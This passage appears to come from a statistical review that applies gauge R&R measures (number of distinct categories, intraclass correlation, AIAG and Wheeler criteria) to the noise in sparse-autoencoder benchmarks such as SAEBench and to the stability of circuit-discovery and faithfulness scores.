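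Carrión García and Grisales del Río credit Wheeler and Lyday's 1989 work as the origin of ndc. Wheeler has spent decades criticising the percentages that AIAG uses with it. AIAG expresses each source of variation as a share of the total standard deviation. In an example from Ermer's *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies*, the shares are 15.68% for equipment, 17.76% for operators and 97.18% for parts, which add up to 130.62%. When the shares are calculated from variances, using an ANOVA of the same data, they are 3.45% for equipment, 2.18% for operators and 94.37% for parts, which add up to 100%.

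AIAG warns in capital letters in its manual that the percentages won't add up to 100, and its worked example lists the shares of variance next to them. A reader commenting on Wheeler's *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (2011) defended the standard deviation because it is in the same units as the data. The problem doesn't affect ndc, which needs only the ratio of σ_p to σ_g.

An r of 30% means that error makes up 9% of the variance, but the cut-offs are easy to misread because 30% sounds like nearly a third. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018) opens with an instrument at 32%, which would fail AIAG's limits even though about 90% of the variance in its readings comes from real differences between parts.

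Wheeler argues that limits like these throw out useful instruments, and prefers to judge an instrument by its intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_g²) = 1 − r²

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two measurements of the same item. In the invented example it is 0.64, which matches the signal's share in generalizability theory when each method gets a different judge. Wheeler uses it to sort instruments into four classes: First Class above 0.8, Second Class from 0.5 to 0.8, Third Class from 0.2 to 0.5, and Fourth Class below 0.2. SPC for Excel's *Evaluating the Measurement Process* explains these classes by how much the instrument weakens a signal and how well it can detect a large shift.

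If every true value rises by one σ_p, the rise relative to the total spread of the readings is σ_p/σ_total, which is the square root of the intraclass correlation. With an intraclass correlation of 0.8, the shift therefore looks about 11% smaller than it would with a perfect instrument. It looks about 29% smaller at 0.5 and 55% smaller at 0.2.

All of these measures come from the same ratio, so one table can hold them:

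| Error share r | Intraclass correlation | ndc before rounding | Random pairs in correct order | AIAG's limits on r | Wheeler's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 14.1 | 97% | Edge of acceptable | First |
| 27% | 0.93 | 5.0 | 91% | Conditional | First |
| 30% | 0.91 | 4.5 | 90% | Edge of unacceptable | First |
| 45% | 0.80 | 2.8 | 85% | Unacceptable | Edge of First and Second |
| 60% (invented example) | 0.64 | 1.9 | 80% | Unacceptable | Second |
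| 71% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 75% | Unacceptable | Edge of Second and Third |
| 89% | 0.20 | 0.7 | 65% | Unacceptable | Edge of Third and Fourth |

Wheeler's method can rate an instrument First Class even when its r is 44%, far above AIAG's limit. In a worked example of the method from SAS, an instrument with an intraclass correlation of 0.9327 is First Class, but its r is about 26%, so AIAG would accept it only for some applications.

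Wheeler's classes suit a factory that monitors a process over time, where readings keep arriving and the aim is to notice a large shift. A Second Class instrument can do that. Ranking methods on a leaderboard from one score each requires more precision, and a metric that only just qualifies as First Class would still put about 15% of random pairs in the wrong order. A hostile commenter on the 2011 article also objected that Wheeler's approach can't show whether an instrument is adequate for checking a specification. Neither the intraclass correlation nor ndc includes a specification limit.

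AIAG says that using its limits alone as thresholds is not an acceptable practice. It gives the example of a room thermostat, which can have an r of up to 30% and still keep people comfortable, though a laboratory might need something much better. This hasn't satisfied Wheeler, who says the AIAG group gave the criticisms an award in 1992 but changed very little, and who was still writing in 2021 that the original problems remained uncorrected.

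### How uncertain the count is

Michael Petrovich, another commenter on the 2011 article, went further than Wheeler and called any ratio of measurement error to total variation "bogus", partly because studies include so few parts. Wheeler defended the intraclass correlation as theoretically sound but agreed that a typical study estimates the variation between parts imprecisely, which makes every ratio that uses this estimate very uncertain.

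A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for number of distinct categories* starts from lower and upper limits, L and U, for measurement error's share of the total variance. Putting each into the formula for ndc gives

lower limit = √(2(1 − U)/U)

upper limit = √(2(1 − L)/L)

A larger error share means fewer categories, so U gives the lower limit for ndc and L gives the upper limit. In the invented example, the approximate 95% limits for r were 23% and 97%. Squaring them gives L and U, and the interval for ndc runs from about 0.4 to 6. Thirty scores are therefore too few to distinguish a metric that orders 58% of random pairs correctly, which is barely better than guessing, from one that orders 93% correctly and passes AIAG's rule.

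The example in AIAG's manual has the same weakness. Three operators measured ten parts three times each, and the analysis gave an r of 27.9% and an ndc of 4.86. That rounds down to 4, below the required 5, but the manual's sample report still lists the instrument as acceptable for process control and analysis. The 90% limits for σ_g are 0.237 and 1.033. Even if the estimate of σ_p were exact, ndc could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2 within those limits.

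Measuring more parts would make the ndc estimate more precise, but only slowly. If a metric has a true ndc of 5 and σ_g is known perfectly, the errors in σ_p that Minitab found in its simulations imply that 95% of studies with five parts would report an unrounded ndc between about 1.7 and 8.4. The range would be 2.8 to 7.2 with ten parts and 3.8 to 6.2 with 35. A benchmark paper that compares five or ten SAEs could therefore easily report an ndc on either side of AIAG's limit by chance.

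Rounding the count hides differences in the underlying ratio. SigmaZone's *gage evaluation*, a guide to another statistics package, points out that a reported count of 4 covers a range of ratios, and that any confidence interval applies to the ratio before rounding. Rounding rules also differ. AIAG and Minitab report 1 for anything below 1, while Hoffa and Laux rounded to the nearest whole number. When Carrión García and Grisales del Río recalculated one of their published values of 1, they got 0.73.

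The formula is undefined when the estimate of σ_g is zero, because it divides by σ_g. In that case, SigmaZone's software prints a sentence of explanation instead of a count. This will rarely happen in a factory, but it easily could to an interpretability researcher who fixes the random seed and uses a single judge.

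## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, which Chanin helped build. Chanin scored one SAE repeatedly, then tested whether the metrics could tell apart the SAEs within each of two sets, one of very different SAEs and one of very similar ones. The audit doesn't give an ndc for any metric, but its figures are detailed enough to derive rough values.

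### The six metrics

Two of the six metrics in the audit, sae-probes and the older sparse probing, test whether a few features capture a concept. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets, while sparse probing has only 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession, drawn from five datasets. Sae-probes also tunes each classifier by trying several settings on held-out data.

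Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off features can repair a biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it can succeed by detecting gender instead of profession. They then switch off the N features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

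SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_unbiased − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and A_unbiased is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. A score of 1 means that removing the features solved the problem, and 0 means that it made no difference.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. It trains one classifier for each class, switches off the N features that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others do on average. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of Amazon reviews, where removing the features for books should lower the accuracy of the book classifier but not that of the electronics classifier.

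RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one fact in a model without disturbing others. For instance, they might transfer feature values so that the model places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language. The cause score measures whether the edit works, the isolation score measures whether the other facts stay the same, and the disentangle score is the average of the two.

The last metric, autointerp, is the automated explanation score. SAEBench tests each description on 14 passages, ten of them random. A judge that rejected every passage would be right about 71% of the time, so meaningful scores lie in a fairly narrow range above that.

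Most of these metrics have several versions with different values of k or N. The metrics and basic measures such as reconstruction error make up the 34 scores that Chanin compares on the set of similar SAEs.

### Rescoring the same SAE

The sae-probes score of 0.800 comes from the audit's first experiment, in which Chanin ran every benchmark five times on the same SAE. That SAE has about 65,000 features and belongs to Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Chanin turned off the reuse of stored activations so that each run was a new measurement. Any variation in the scores is therefore reseed noise.

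If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the minimum reliable difference between two single runs is

2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93·s

The 2.776 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If Chanin knew the noise exactly, 1.96 would take its place, which gives the factor of 2.77. The audit gives these results:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
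|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
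| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

TPP is especially noisy relative to its scores. With N = 10, the SAE's mean score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010, which implies a minimum reliable difference of about 0.039. The mean score is smaller than this, so one run couldn't show that this SAE was better than one that scored zero.

RAVEL disentangle varies much less across seeds than the two scores it averages. The cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so if their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. It is actually 0.001, so the errors must almost cancel. A seed that makes the edit more successful also makes it damage other facts more, probably because each run trains a new selection of features to balance the two aims. Researchers who report only the cause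 score will therefore see differences that come mostly from how each run happened to balance them.

Chanin also compared the results for a smaller Gemma Scope SAE (about 16,000 features) with the scores SAEBench's developers had published for it. On SCR with N = 500, the published score was 0.344 and Chanin's five runs averaged 0.302. On TPP with N = 10, the published score was 0.025 and the runs averaged 0.037. The SAE and the benchmark were the same, so a researcher who compared a new SAE with the published scores could mistake differences of this size for progress.

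### Does the noise depend on the SAE?

Chanin repeated the experiment on that smaller SAE and on SAEs for two other language models, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. (RAVEL ran only on the Gemma SAEs because SAEBench's version has no data for the other two models.) The broad pattern was the same, with probing and autointerp much steadier than SCR and TPP.

According to the audit, reseed noise varies between SAEs by up to about twofold, but its tables contain larger differences. For SCR with N = 500, the standard deviation is 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 SAE. From these values, the formula gives minimum reliable differences of about 0.03 and 0.24. The published thresholds are a useful rough guide, but anyone comparing other SAEs on SCR or TPP should measure the noise again.

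The advantage of sae-probes over ordinary sparse probing also depends on the SAE. At k = 1, the standard deviation of sae-probes is about one-ninth that of ordinary sparse probing on the large Gemma SAE, but both have a standard deviation of 0.003 on the Llama SAE.

Low reseed noise doesn't guarantee that a metric can distinguish two SAEs. The two Gemma Scope SAEs average 0.800 and 0.806 on sae-probes with k = 5, which is too close for single runs to separate. SCR with N = 10 is several times noisier, but their averages of 0.174 and 0.287 differ by more than three times the minimum reliable difference. The smaller SAE scores higher on SCR, while the larger one scores higher on autointerp by 0.019, just above that metric's minimum reliable difference. Both results fit the trends Karvonen and colleagues found across Gemma Scope, where larger SAEs had better autointerp scores and worse SCR scores.

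### What reseeding misses

Reseeding measures repeatability but not reproducibility, because it doesn't vary conditions such as the judge and the body of text. For autointerp, Chanin ran one variation that kept the same 1,000 features in every run, so only the judging could vary. On the large Gemma SAE, this halved the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002, so the choice of features accounts for roughly three-quarters of the reseed variance there. On the smaller Gemma SAE, fixing the features made no visible difference.

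Averaging over 1,000 features also hides how unstable the individual scores are. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation of feature scores from different random draws of activating examples. For detection, the metric closest to SAEBench's autointerp, it was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, a larger language model. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Yet the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four quite different bodies of text. The average could therefore be reliable to within a few hundredths even when individual scores are a poor guide to which features have good explanations.

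To catch this, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation on several draws and treating a metric as unreliable if its intraclass correlation falls below 0.5. They also ask researchers to check that the top features overlap at least twice as often as expected by chance. These checks apply to scores for individual features, so an SAE's average score can be fairly repeatable even when the metric fails both.

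### Four very different SAEs

Chanin trained two sets of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B to test how well the metrics distinguish between SAEs. The first set, the wide panel, contains four SAEs that differ substantially. Two use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. The other two use Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first few thousand features also work as a dictionary on their own. One SAE of each design averages 50 active features per token (a word or piece of a word), and the other averages 100.

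Chanin trained each SAE once, on 1.5 billion tokens, and scored 28 snapshots saved during training. The audit's signal-to-noise ratio is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the snapshot scores around each SAE's smoothed training curve. If we treat the first as σ_p and the second as σ_g, the ndc is √2 times this ratio. The last two columns below are derived, and the final one uses the formula for ordering random pairs from single scores.

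| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio | Derived ndc | Random pairs in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | 20 | 98% |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 | 7.6–9.3 | 94–95% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 93% |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 | 4.9–5.5 | 91–92% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 | 3.7 | 88% |
| Autointerp | 1.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| SCR, N = 50 or more | 1.5 | 2.1 | 81% |
| RAVEL cause and isolation | 0.7–1.0 | 1.0–1.4 | 69–75% |

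On this panel, sae-probes easily meets AIAG's rule that a measurement should distinguish at least five categories, while autointerp does not. Reconstruction error distinguishes far more categories than either, but it measures how accurately an SAE reproduces the activations, which may be only weakly related to whether its features are meaningful.

Chanin describes choosing a winner from one snapshot as "roughly a coin flip" for metrics with a ratio of 2 or less. That seems too pessimistic, because a metric with a ratio of 1.8 orders about five pairs in six correctly, and even one with a ratio of 1 orders three in four correctly.

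However, all the figures in the table exclude training-seed noise, because Chanin trained each SAE only once. (One run took about 12 hours on a high-end GPU.) The figures therefore apply only to these four SAEs, not to the training recipes used to make them.

### Four similar SAEs

The second set, the close panel, has four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three training seeds for each variant and nine snapshots of every run. The variants differ only in how many nested dictionaries each training step samples, from one to four. This set is nearer to the comparisons researchers usually make. Chanin trained each SAE on 300 million tokens.

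For every metric, the audit gives the share of variance that comes from each of three sources: variants, training seeds and snapshots. Chanin simulated pure noise 5,000 times to see how large the variants' share could get by chance. That share exceeded 0.10 in about 2% of the simulations and 0.20 in less than 0.1%.

Seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. The audit groups four of these as reconstruction metrics: reconstruction error, two closely related metrics, and the fraction of features that ever activate. The other three were sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. Twelve more fell between 0.10 and 0.20, which Chanin treats as weak evidence, and the remaining 15 showed no detectable signal.

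If everything except the difference between variants counts as measurement error, the ndc is

ndc = √2 · √(share / (1 − share))

where "share" is the variants' share. This gives about 2.7 for the fraction of live features, 1.1 for reconstruction error, 0.9 for sae-probes at k = 1 and 0.4 for SCR with N = 10. By this measure, no metric comes close to five categories.

### Correcting the shares

These values are biased in two ways. The first bias makes the metrics look better than they are, because the variants' share still includes some chance variation from training. Subtracting a third of the seed share corrects for this.

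The correction matters most where retraining changes the scores a lot. For SCR with N = 20, the variants' share is 0.15, which counts as weak evidence in the audit. But the seed share is 0.68, and a third of that is about 0.23, which is larger than the variants' share, so luck in training could easily explain the whole difference. The simulated noise doesn't show this because it treats a run's nine snapshots as independent, whereas a lucky seed affects all nine.

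The second bias makes the metrics look worse than they are. SAEs improve during training, so some of the variation between snapshots is real progress. Reconstruction error, for example, has an ndc of only 1.1, yet it ranked the four variants in the same order for all three seeds. Most of its measured noise comes from differences between early and late snapshots, which don't matter when choosing between finished SAEs.

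The shares don't show how much of the snapshot variation is progress, so they only allow a range. The low end counts all of that variation as noise, while the high end counts all of it as progress that the variants share, which leaves only training-seed noise. The last three columns are derived.

| Metric | Shares: variant / seed / snapshot | Uncorrected ndc | Corrected, low end | Corrected, high end |
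|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of live features | 0.78 / 0.00 / 0.22 | 2.7 | 2.7 | over 17 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 / 0.00 / 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.1 | over 12 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 / 0.08 / 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 / 0.09 / 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 / 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 / 0.11 / 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
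| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 / 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 / 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Even at the high end, sae-probes can separate these variants into only about two groups. A zero means that the variants showed no difference beyond random variation between training runs, though a larger study might find one. All of these values are rough because they come from four variants and three seeds, and Chanin warns against reading much into individual shares, especially those between 0.05 and 0.20.

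Seed shares are near zero for reconstruction error but very large for SCR and sparse probing. Research on how features change when an SAE is retrained may explain this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes evidence that the features that differ between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and, as a group, cover similar directions in the model's activations each time. A metric that uses the whole dictionary would therefore hardly change, but one that depends on the single best feature for a concept could change a lot when retraining divides the concept up differently.

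### Is the number of reliable metrics really seven?

A standard test for a difference between the variants treats each training run as one observation. The test statistic is three times the variants' share divided by the seed share. It should be around 1 if the variants are equally good, and with four variants and three seeds it must exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level.

Using the published shares, sae-probes scores about 10 at k = 1 and 8 at k = 5, and passes at both. RAVEL disentangle, one of the seven, scores 2.9 and fails. It also ranked the variants less consistently between seeds. In Chanin's calculation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, RAVEL disentangle averaged 0.20, compared with 0.67 for both versions of sae-probes.

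Some metrics that the audit leaves out also pass the same test. TPP with N = 500, for example, scores about 15, and its rankings agreed at 0.87. The variants' share is only 0.05 because the scores change so much during training, which hides a fairly consistent order. However, the scores fall as training continues, so that order may be consistently wrong.

### Different seeds, different winners

Chanin also recorded which variant scored best on each seed. The best variant was different on every seed for nine of the 34 metrics: SCR with N = 5, 10 and 50, TPP with N = 10, 20 and 100, sparse probing with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 16, and RAVEL cause. A researcher who trained each variant once and used one of these metrics could have concluded that any of three variants was the best, depending on the seed.

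This sounds damning, but Chanin points out that chance often produces the same result. If each seed picked one of the four variants at random, all three picks would differ 37.5% of the time. That would be about 13 of 34 metrics, more than the nine observed. The number of metrics that agreed on one winner is more informative. Random picks would all match only about 6% of the time, or for two metrics in 34, but nine metrics named the same winner on every seed. (They aren't nine independent pieces of evidence, because several measure reconstruction in slightly different ways.)

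Two metrics can rank the same variants differently even when each gives a consistent ranking across seeds. The variant with one sampled dictionary scored better on the reconstruction metrics on every seed, while the variant with two always scored better on sae-probes at k = 5. Someone choosing between these recipes would have to decide which property matters more, and more runs wouldn't settle that.

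### Why the same metric passes and fails

The uncorrected ndc for sae-probes at k = 1 drops from between 7.6 and 9.3 on the wide panel to 0.9 on the close panel, mainly because the wide panel mixes two designs and two levels of sparsity. This mix raises σ_p, just as adding a weak baseline would.

Some of the drop comes from defining noise differently on the two panels. On the wide panel, Chanin removed the training trend and had no training-seed noise to include, whereas the close panel's shares include both. But Chanin also calculated the signal-to-noise ratio the same way for both panels, as a filter for another analysis. The ratio was at least 1 for 30 metrics on the wide panel and 17 on the close panel, so the difference between the SAEs must account for a good part of the drop.

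That other analysis compared how the metrics that passed the filter ranked the SAEs. The average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44 on the wide panel and 0.08 on the close one. On the close panel, even the sparse probing rankings for k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

SAEBench can therefore support some conclusions about large differences. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30% to 40% on SCR and on a measure of absorption, in which one feature activates in place of another on some inputs. A 30% gain for the large Gemma SAE, which scores 0.263 on SCR with N = 20, would be about 0.08. The minimum reliable difference for that SAE is about 0.03, so reseed noise is unlikely to explain such a gain. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that some metrics are noisy and that probing scores fall within a narrow range. They recommend training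 SAEs at several sparsity levels to check that an improvement is real.

### After the audit

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the audit. Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, partly because they also failed tests of whether they track SAE quality. Researchers still use them, however. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* used TPP in August 2026, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* used both in November 2026.

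Comparisons of SAEs still report small differences. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) built an SAE from the features most likely to reappear when training starts from another seed. This SAE scored modestly lower than standard SAEs on SCR and TPP, and slightly higher on autointerp and sparse probing with k = 1. The paper's conclusion that the new SAE is broadly competitive seems reasonable. It would be risky to treat the individual gains and losses as real effects, because sparse probing with k = 1 showed no signal on the close panel once the seed noise was subtracted.

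Chanin's suggestions for better metrics include using more datasets, making the internal classifiers more reliable, and replacing random samples of features with a reproducible selection. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that some features stop activating when someone paraphrases a passage, even though they look interpretable on their strongest examples. It recommends reporting the reliability of features alongside reconstruction, because one can improve while the other gets worse.

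Another option is to do part of the testing without real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to distinguish improvements in SAE design. Because the true features of a real model are unknown, their benchmark generates artificial activations from a known set of features, so researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found them. The activations follow the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions, which may not hold fully in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum test. A design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

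## Circuit discovery and faithfulness scores

Unlike an SAE benchmark, which produces a number, a circuit discovery method produces a list of connections, so noise can change both that explanation and any score researchers calculate from it.

### From edge scores to a circuit

Researchers looking for a circuit treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model still used as a standard test case. A circuit may contain only twenty of these edges.

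To score the edges, researchers need pairs of prompts. A clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a third name, so the sentence no longer points to Mary. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt but give one edge the value it would carry on the corrupted prompt. The exact effect of that edge is

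effect = Y(clean prompt, one edge corrupted) − Y(clean prompt)

where Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one.

This takes two runs of the model per edge, or about 65,000 runs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a shortcut that estimates every edge's effect at once:

effect ≈ (change in the edge's value) × (gradient of Y with respect to that value)

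The gradient measures how fast Y responds to a tiny change, so the estimate is poor when the response isn't linear. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over many points between the clean and corrupted prompts. Whichever method they use, researchers average each edge's score over a dataset, keep the edges with the largest averages (ignoring the sign), and remove any that no longer connect to the rest.

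An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation was about half the mean for exact effects and often larger than the mean for EAP's estimates. This variation isn't all measurement error, because an edge may matter more for some prompts than for others. But it causes error when researchers use the average over a sample to estimate the average over all prompts of that kind. With 100 prompts, the standard error of an edge's average would be about 5% of the mean for exact effects and often more than 10% for EAP.

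An error of 5% in an edge's score can change whether the edge makes the cut-off. Suppose a circuit keeps the ten highest-scoring edges, and the true averages of the tenth and eleventh are 0.051 and 0.050. If their errors are independent, a new sample of 100 prompts would put them in the wrong order about 39% of the time, even if each prompt's effects were computed exactly.

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits. Swapping one edge in a ten-edge circuit leaves nine shared edges out of eleven, a Jaccard index of 0.82.

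### New samples of data

Méloux and colleagues measured this instability with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the existing dataset. They resampled 100 times, rebuilt the circuit with EAP-IG each time, and compared every pair of circuits. The overlap averaged 0.561 across eight combinations of model and task. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

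Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement (choosing between a singular and a plural verb) met this threshold. Its overlap was 1.00, but the circuit had only one edge. Without that case, the average overlap falls to 0.50. The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet, since replacing one of six edges lowers the overlap to 0.71.

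The average circuit error was 0.440, so the circuit and the full model gave different answers on 44% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues read this as evidence that the circuits don't generalise to small changes in the data. Their other results suggest that resampling wasn't the main cause. On the task of naming the right person, the circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, already had an error of 0.69 on the original data, and its error after resampling was also 0.69.

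Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, which means that researchers can reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's value. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that each gradient should instead count in proportion to how much the value changes at that point. Their method, CEAP, calculates

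score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in the edge's value during step k)

Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays constant, while the gradient is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The edge changes the output by 2, and CEAP gives 2. EAP-IG gives 1 because it averages the gradient over the whole path, including the half where the edge's value doesn't change.

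Wu and colleagues tested both methods on four models and three tasks, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG's, but they weren't consistently more faithful. Four samples give only six pairs of circuits to compare, and the pairs aren't independent, but the pattern held across most of the models and tasks.

Another remedy is to discard edges with unstable scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, calculate a confidence interval for each edge from bootstrap samples and keep the edge only if the interval lies clearly on one side of zero. However, they divide the spread of the bootstrap averages by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. That spread is already the standard error, so with 100 samples the interval is ten times too narrow, and drawing more bootstrap samples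 would narrow it further without any new data. The filter can still remove the least stable edges, but an edge that passes isn't 95% certain to have the right sign.

### Do paraphrases use the same circuit?

Two results on rewording prompts seem to conflict. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts and found an average circuit overlap of 0.799, well above the bootstrap figure. Wu and colleagues found that prompts written from different templates (sentence patterns with blanks for the nouns and verbs) can activate almost entirely separate circuits.

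Méloux and colleagues built one circuit from each paraphrased dataset, averaging over all its prompts, and compared those circuits, whereas Wu and colleagues built a circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits of prompts from different templates. If a model uses one set of edges on half the prompts in a dataset and another set on the other half, averaging gives both sets high scores. A second dataset with the same mixture would produce nearly the same circuit, even though the model doesn't use all of it on any single prompt.

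The tasks also differed. The near-zero overlap came from GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, a task that Méloux and colleagues left out of their paraphrasing test. The agreement templates vary in grammar as well as wording. One prompt begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", while another is "The teachers the parent". When Wu and colleagues applied the circuit from the first prompt to the second, the model favoured the wrong verb form.

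Circuits for different templates can also overlap substantially. On two programming tasks, Wu and colleagues found average overlaps between templates of 0.21 to 0.45 across 12 small code models. Two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03.

Méloux and colleagues' averages also don't establish that rewording matters less than sampling. The table gives the overlaps for the five combinations that went through all their tests.

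| Model and task | Bootstrap | Newly generated dataset | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, right person | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, right person | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, right person | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average (derived) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

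(In the "later year" task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a number above 52.)

Newly generated datasets should vary at least as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, yet their circuits agreed far more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the right-person task, circuit error was also lower with new datasets (0.22) than with the bootstrap (0.69). The experiments therefore probably differed in some other way, such as dataset size.

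### Different settings, similar errors

Researchers also have to choose how to estimate the effects, how to combine them over prompts, and what values to put in the edges outside the circuit. Méloux and colleagues varied these choices while keeping the data fixed. For each task, they compared the resulting circuits with the most typical one, which they call the median circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap fell as low as 0.086 on the later-year task and 0.071 on the right-person task. Given the published circuit sizes, an overlap of 0.071 means that a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit shared one edge.

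Two circuits with low overlap don't always contradict each other. For the base version of the same Llama model, one setting produced a circuit of 448 edges, whose overlap with the seven-edge median circuit was 0.016. Circuits of those sizes can't have a higher overlap, so the larger one must contain all seven edges. Méloux and colleagues note that their measure counts every edge equally and might miss a stable core. They built 330 circuits for GPT-2 small, changing many settings at once. Across those circuits, 464 edges appeared at least once, and the most common edge appeared in about 92% of them.

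*CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by the fraction of pruning settings under which it remains in the graph. The method works on the graph for a single prompt, so it tests sensitivity to the pruning cut-off but not to the choice of prompts.

Circuits with different edges can have nearly the same error. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of the seven settings gave circuit errors of 0.19 or 0.20, although the circuits had between 10 and 28 edges and some barely overlapped. One reason is that edges near the cut-off have small effects, so swapping them hardly changes the output. Another is that a model may contain several sub-networks that can each perform the task, in which case no amount of data would identify one true circuit.

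Another possible explanation for the published figures is that the circuits all behave much like an empty circuit, since circuits this small leave almost the whole model overwritten with corrupted values. Five of the six circuits had the same average distance from the full model's output probabilities, to two significant figures. Circuit error can't rule out this explanation because, unlike faithfulness, it doesn't subtract what an empty circuit would achieve.

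### Why faithfulness scores explode

The faithfulness score divides the effect that the circuit reproduces by the effect in the full model:

faithfulness = (Y_circuit − Y_empty) / (Y_full − Y_empty)

Y_empty is the value of Y with every edge corrupted. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Wu and colleagues use the distance from 1, which they call unfaithfulness.

A ratio is sensitive to error when its denominator is small. For R = A/B, where the errors in A and B are small compared with A and B themselves, the standard approximation is

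(σ_R/R)² ≈ (σ_A/A)² + (σ_B/B)² − 2·cov(A,B)/(A·B)

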